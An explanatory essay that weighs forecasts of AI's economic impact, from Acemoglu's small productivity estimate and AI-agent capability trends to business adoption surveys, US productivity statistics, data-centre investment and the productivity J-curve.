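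Acemoglu thinks new tasks matter, but he leaves them out of his estimate because, as he said in MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, "I don't think we know those yet." He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*, that the largest gains would come from AI that lets workers do things they couldn't do before, and gave podcasts as an example of a new product that greatly expanded demand for news. His paper adds that some new tasks could do harm, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, which would raise GDP without making anyone better off.

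That is a fair reason not to put a number on new tasks, but it means 0.66 percent estimates only part of AI's effect. The paper's phrase "no more than" wrongly suggests that the figure is an upper limit on the whole effect.

Faster research could matter more than new tasks because it could raise growth permanently, while automating existing work raises output once and then stops adding to growth. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares the one-time gain to that from the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until everyone had one. The microscope had a longer effect because it helped people make further discoveries. Baily and colleagues regard AI's effect on innovation as a crucial open question.

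Aghion and Bunel leave research out of their numbers too, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They also point out that AI can propose millions of new materials, but someone still has to make and test them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a more general version of this argument by the economist Charles Jones, who calls the steps that AI can't do "weak links" because they hold back the whole process however fast the other steps become. The same summary cites a 2026 model in which growth can become explosive despite such bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough.

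Forecasters can expect rapid progress in AI without expecting equally rapid economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) say they believe an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. Even so, they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a baseline. US growth has averaged about 3 percent since 1947, so their baseline still implies an extra one to two percentage points a year, many times what Acemoglu expects.

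### What AI agents change

All of Acemoglu's evidence on tasks predates AI agents, which carry out long series of steps on their own. In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a computer can check.

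For work like this, a saving of 27 percent is out of date because it describes a person working with a chatbot. An agent that finishes a day's programming alone saves most of the day. But programming is a small part of the economy, and a larger saving alone can't raise the formula's result above 2.5 percent while the share of tasks stays at 4.6 percent. It matters more whether agents can do work that Eloundou and colleagues counted as out of reach in 2023. They probably can, since agents can now do many tasks that were too long or had too many steps for a chatbot. Nobody has yet measured how much this adds to the 20 percent.

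In Merali's experiment, AI raised earnings by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing, but by only $0.34 on tasks that needed several steps and outside tools, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants worked in a plain chat window with few tools, so we can't infer much about agents from the small gain.

Another of Merali's results suggests why better AI may not bring proportionate gains. Graders gave the answers that the strongest models wrote alone more than 6 points out of 7. When people worked with AI, their answers averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, so people using the best models made the answers worse. People did work faster with newer models. Firms could avoid this loss of quality by letting AI do such tasks alone, but Acemoglu doubts that this is the right aim. In MIT Stone Center's *AI agents are not your coworkers*, he said that companies market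 agents as replacements for people, and "that's just a losing proposition". He wants developers to design agents that improve what people can do.

Acemoglu has acknowledged that he could be wrong about the share of tasks. In Fortune's *Markets overestimated AI-driven productivity gains* (2024), he wrote that within a few years generative AI might do "much more than the 4.6%" or transform science, but he thought both unlikely because firms would adopt it slowly. A month earlier, The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024) reported that the threshold he had in mind was AI automating about 40 percent of a typical worker's tasks. In his formula, that would raise TFP by nearly 6 percent over ten years, close to Aghion and Bunel's result.

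His published numbers have hardly changed since. In June 2026 Lichtenberg reported them as a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over the next decade, with 5 percent of tasks affected and a GDP gain of 1 to 1.5 percent. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects posts from October in which Acemoglu wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities" and that AI is "potentially very important and transformative". He was writing about the technology's dangers and who should control it, and gave no new productivity estimate with either remark.

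## Have AI adoption and productivity followed the predicted path?

AI adoption has already passed the level McKinsey forecast for 2030 in its 2018 paper, when measured by the kind of company survey McKinsey used in 2017. But most firms still use AI for little of their work, and productivity has grown much more slowly than the $13 trillion forecast requires.

### The model behind the S-curve

In the surveys behind the 2018 paper, 33 percent of firms had adopted AI by 2017. Bughin and colleagues built a statistical model of which firms had adopted it, then used the model to project later years, assuming the same relationships would hold. In their projection, adoption follows an S-curve to about 70 percent in 2030, while absorption, or how far firms use AI in their operations, reaches 29 percent in 2025 and 48 percent in 2030.

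Bughin's forecast runs to 2030, but its model was fitted to 2017 data and reflects what adopting AI involved then, when a firm often needed its own data and specialists. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, firms have been able to start with a subscription. Bughin and his coauthors didn't foresee generative AI, and they couldn't have learned from their surveys how cheap it would become to try AI.

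The curve also depends on rivalry. If firms feel no pressure from competitors that adopt AI, absorption in 2030 is 35 percent instead of 48. The authors estimated that 10 percent more absorption adds about 1.4 percentage points to GDP. Since 35 is 27 percent below 48, removing the pressure would cut the GDP gain by almost 4 points, from 16 percent to roughly 12, or about $10 trillion. This estimate is rough because it applies a figure for a 10 percent change to a much larger one. With less rivalry, firms might also take fewer sales from one another, which would shrink the paper's 17-point deduction for competition.

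A survey taken at one moment is weak evidence about whether competitive pressure leads firms to adopt AI. Firms in the same industry may adopt it together because it suits their work, and in the data this looks much like firms copying their rivals.

### Adoption since 2017

McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale* reports that 88 percent of organisations used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up ten percentage points from a year earlier. That is well above the 70 percent in the simulation for 2030. But the report's series starts at 20 percent in 2017, whereas the 2018 paper gave 33 percent for that year, because the paper counted any investment in AI, even a trial, while the later series counts use.

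The US Census Bureau gets much lower numbers from its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers 1.2 million businesses in rotation. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10 percent did, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). When the bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, the figure rose to about 18 percent.

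The figure has since risen steadily, from 17.3 percent in November 2025 to 24.6 percent in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's page that tabulates the Census results. The new wording therefore added about as much to the figure as the next eleven months of growth.

The bureau changed the question again in October 2026, this time because of an executive order. It now asks firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", which it explains was formerly called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, asked whether the new term would affect the answers. In the next two surveys, 24.2 and 25.0 percent of firms said yes, so any effect was small.

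Short dips in this survey can be misleading. In September 2025, the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart in which AI use among companies with 250 or more employees appeared to be falling. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use among these companies, as measured by the survey's broader question, had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

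Three other sources help explain the gap between 25 and 88 percent. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the Census figures with one survey of US executives and another of workers. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weights the Census answers by each firm's number of employees.

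| Source | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 2025 | Organisations using AI in at least one function | 88% |
| Allen, executive survey | November 2025 | US workforce at firms that have adopted AI | 78% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Firms in four countries actively using AI | 69% |
| Allen, worker survey | November 2025 | US workforce using generative AI at work | 41% |
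| Bonney and colleagues | November 2025 to January 2026 | US firms using AI, weighted by employment | 32% |
| Kent Applied, from Census data | To 1 November 2026 | US firms using AI in any function | 25% |

Firm size accounts for part of the spread in survey results. About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees. Those with 250 or more make up under 1 percent of firms but employ 56 percent of workers, and they use AI most. Allen thinks the spread probably comes mainly from differences in whom the surveys sample and what they count.

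Firm size explains only part of the gap. Weighting the Census answers by employment raises the figure from 18 to 32 percent, but the executive survey, weighted the same way and taken at about the same time, gives 78 percent. Allen's other suggestions probably explain much of the rest. Firms answering the Census may take the question to mean substantial use, and senior executives may feel pressure to report that their companies use AI.

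The 2018 paper defines adoption loosely, so the executive surveys match its definition more closely than the Census count does, and they show adoption ahead of the predicted path. Adoption is not ahead by the Census count, which would have to rise another 45 points in about four years to reach 70 percent. That is 11 points a year, and it has been rising by about 8.

Absorption matters more for output than adoption does, and the evidence on it is less favourable to the forecast. Absorption across all firms can't be higher than adoption, because a firm that hasn't adopted AI can't have absorbed any. On the Census measure, 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, so absorption would have been below the simulation's 29 percent even if all of them had used AI for everything they could. On McKinsey's measure 29 percent is possible, but only 7 percent of respondents said their organisations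 had fully scaled AI.

Other measures of how extensively firms and workers use AI are also low. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. In the worker survey that Allen used, 12 percent of the workforce had used generative AI at work every day in the previous week, less than a third of those who used it at all. More than two-thirds of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues use AI regularly, but their use averages only an hour and a half a week.

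### How much faster productivity would have to grow

In the 2018 simulation, AI raises world output by about 1 percent by 2023 and 16 percent by 2030, so it has to add about 2 percent a year in between. That would be unusually fast. Earlier technologies of comparable breadth raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, according to the University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson in *Understanding AI and Productivity* (2026), an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, a US policy organisation.

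Syverson calculates that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. He leaves out the pandemic years, when productivity jumped and then fell back, probably because of changes in which businesses were open and how much of their capacity they used. Total factor productivity shows the same pattern, so the improvement isn't only the result of firms buying more equipment.

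The acceleration from all causes combined is 0.7 percentage points a year, about a third of what the forecast requires from AI alone. This comparison understates the shortfall, because the simulation shows leading countries gaining more than the world average.

AI is also unlikely to have caused all of the 0.7 points. Productivity growth began to pick up in mid-2022, before ChatGPT existed and when investment in AI was still small relative to the economy. Americans had also begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic, and Syverson points out that the timing of this change fits the acceleration better than AI's does. He adds that AI may be contributing now even if something else started the acceleration.

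Even if AI had caused the whole acceleration and the same had happened everywhere, it would have added about 3 percent to output by mid-2026. To meet the forecast, it would have to add another 13 percentage points in the four years to 2030, or about 3 points of extra growth a year.

The latest figures show no such change of pace. US labour productivity rose 2.1 percent from the third quarter of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is about the average since mid-2022, although the share of firms using AI rose by more than 40 percent over nearly the same period.

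The higher figure in headlines, such as Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), is the annualised rate for the third quarter alone, meaning what a year's growth would be if every quarter matched this one. Productivity actually rose about 0.9 percent over the three months. Quarterly growth varies widely, so the twelve-month figure is a better guide to the trend. In manufacturing, the third-quarter annualised rate was only 0.3 percent.

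The forecast was for the whole world, and world output grew by a little over 3 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, no faster than in the 2010s, according to the International Monetary Fund. AI could still have added something if growth would otherwise have slowed, but an extra 2 percentage points a year would be hard to miss.

### Where an effect should show up first

If AI is already raising productivity, the industries that use it most should have improved most. Syverson compared each US sector's use of AI with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025. Information, finance and professional services use AI most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it least.

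Productivity improved more in sectors that use more AI, but the correlation is weak enough to be due to chance. Retail accounts for much of the weakness, since its productivity growth sped up sharply even though few retailers use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large. Syverson describes leaving out retail as living "dangerously". He is right to be wary, because with so few sectors, dropping the one that fits worst will usually make a correlation look stronger.

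Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had made no difference to productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. Over the next three years, the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent, and to reduce employment by 0.7 percent.

That increase in output is less than 0.3 percent a year, about a seventh of what the forecast requires. According to Allen, the same research found that senior leaders expect larger productivity gains from AI than workers do, so executives are not an especially pessimistic group. Their answers leave out companies that don't exist yet, which could produce part of the gain from new products.

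In a Census Bureau survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, Tabarrok reports. Another 2.3 percent said AI had increased their employment, and 2.0 percent that it had reduced it. The answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

In the 2018 simulation, machines replace 17 or 18 percent of working hours by 2030, so one might expect some firms to be cutting staff by now. Firms could instead use the saved hours to produce more with the same people, but that would raise output per worker, and nine in ten executives report no such rise.

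### Spending on data centres

Building data centres raises GDP whether or not anyone becomes more productive by using them. Construction work and equipment count as investment in the year a company pays for them. If the company imports its chips, those imports cancel that part of the increase in GDP. Syverson writes that by 2025 AI infrastructure had become "unmissable even in aggregate investment statistics".

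This spending belongs to a small part of McKinsey's forecast, the 3 percentage points from extra staff and equipment to build and run AI. Replacing labour and creating new products add another 18 points after accounting for competition. A construction boom could produce the 3 points even if AI replaced no labour and led to no new products.

Investment can also raise output per hour without raising TFP. Long-run gains from AI would have to come from the businesses that use the data centres, and the surveys have so far found little gain in those businesses.

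### The productivity J-curve

The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson believes AI's gains are now visible in US productivity. With Syverson and Daniel Rock, he developed the idea of the productivity J-curve, in which a new technology first lowers measured productivity and later raises it. On this view, preparing for AI held down the early productivity figures and led to the faster growth since.

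The J-curve begins with work whose results statisticians don't count as output. Suppose a firm has 100 employees and produces $10 million in goods a year. It assigns five employees to spend a year redesigning how it operates so that it can use AI. Output falls to $9.5 million while the firm pays for the same number of hours, so measured productivity drops by 5 percent. If the five had built a new office instead, statisticians would have counted the building as output. They don't count the redesign, even though it is also an asset.

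The error later reverses. If the redesign works and the same 100 people produce $11 million, productivity appears to have risen by 16 percent from its low point, although the firm produces only 10 percent more than at the start. TFP also overstates the improvement because the redesign now helps produce the goods, much as a machine would, but nobody recorded it as capital, so its contribution is counted as greater efficiency.

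For some earlier technologies, productivity could have been understated for well over a decade, and the cumulative error reached double-digit percentages. Syverson therefore warns that persistently slow productivity growth does not prove that AI has no effect. He also thinks it is too early to say where the economy is on the J-curve.

A slow start is therefore consistent with a later surge, if firms are now spending heavily on training and reorganisation, but also with an effect as small as Acemoglu expects. Productivity statistics alone can't distinguish the two until enough time has passed for a surge to appear.

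A company going through a costly reorganisation should be using AI in many parts of its business, but most adopters use it in three functions or fewer. This suggests that many firms haven't yet made the investments that cause the dip in measured productivity. If so, today's figures leave out little output, and the payoff is further away than Brynjolfsson thinks. His reading is more plausible for information and finance, where firms use AI far more widely.

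The 2018 simulation also has a slow start, but its transition costs reduce actual output, while the J-curve is an error in measuring output. Both could happen at once, and either would make the early years look weak.

The J-curve supports the case for AI better than it supports the forecast. If productivity growth is understated for more than a decade from 2023, when generative AI spread, the surge will come after 2033, too late for a prediction about 2030. For the $13 trillion to arrive by 2030, the dip would have to be short and the recovery faster than any Syverson describes.
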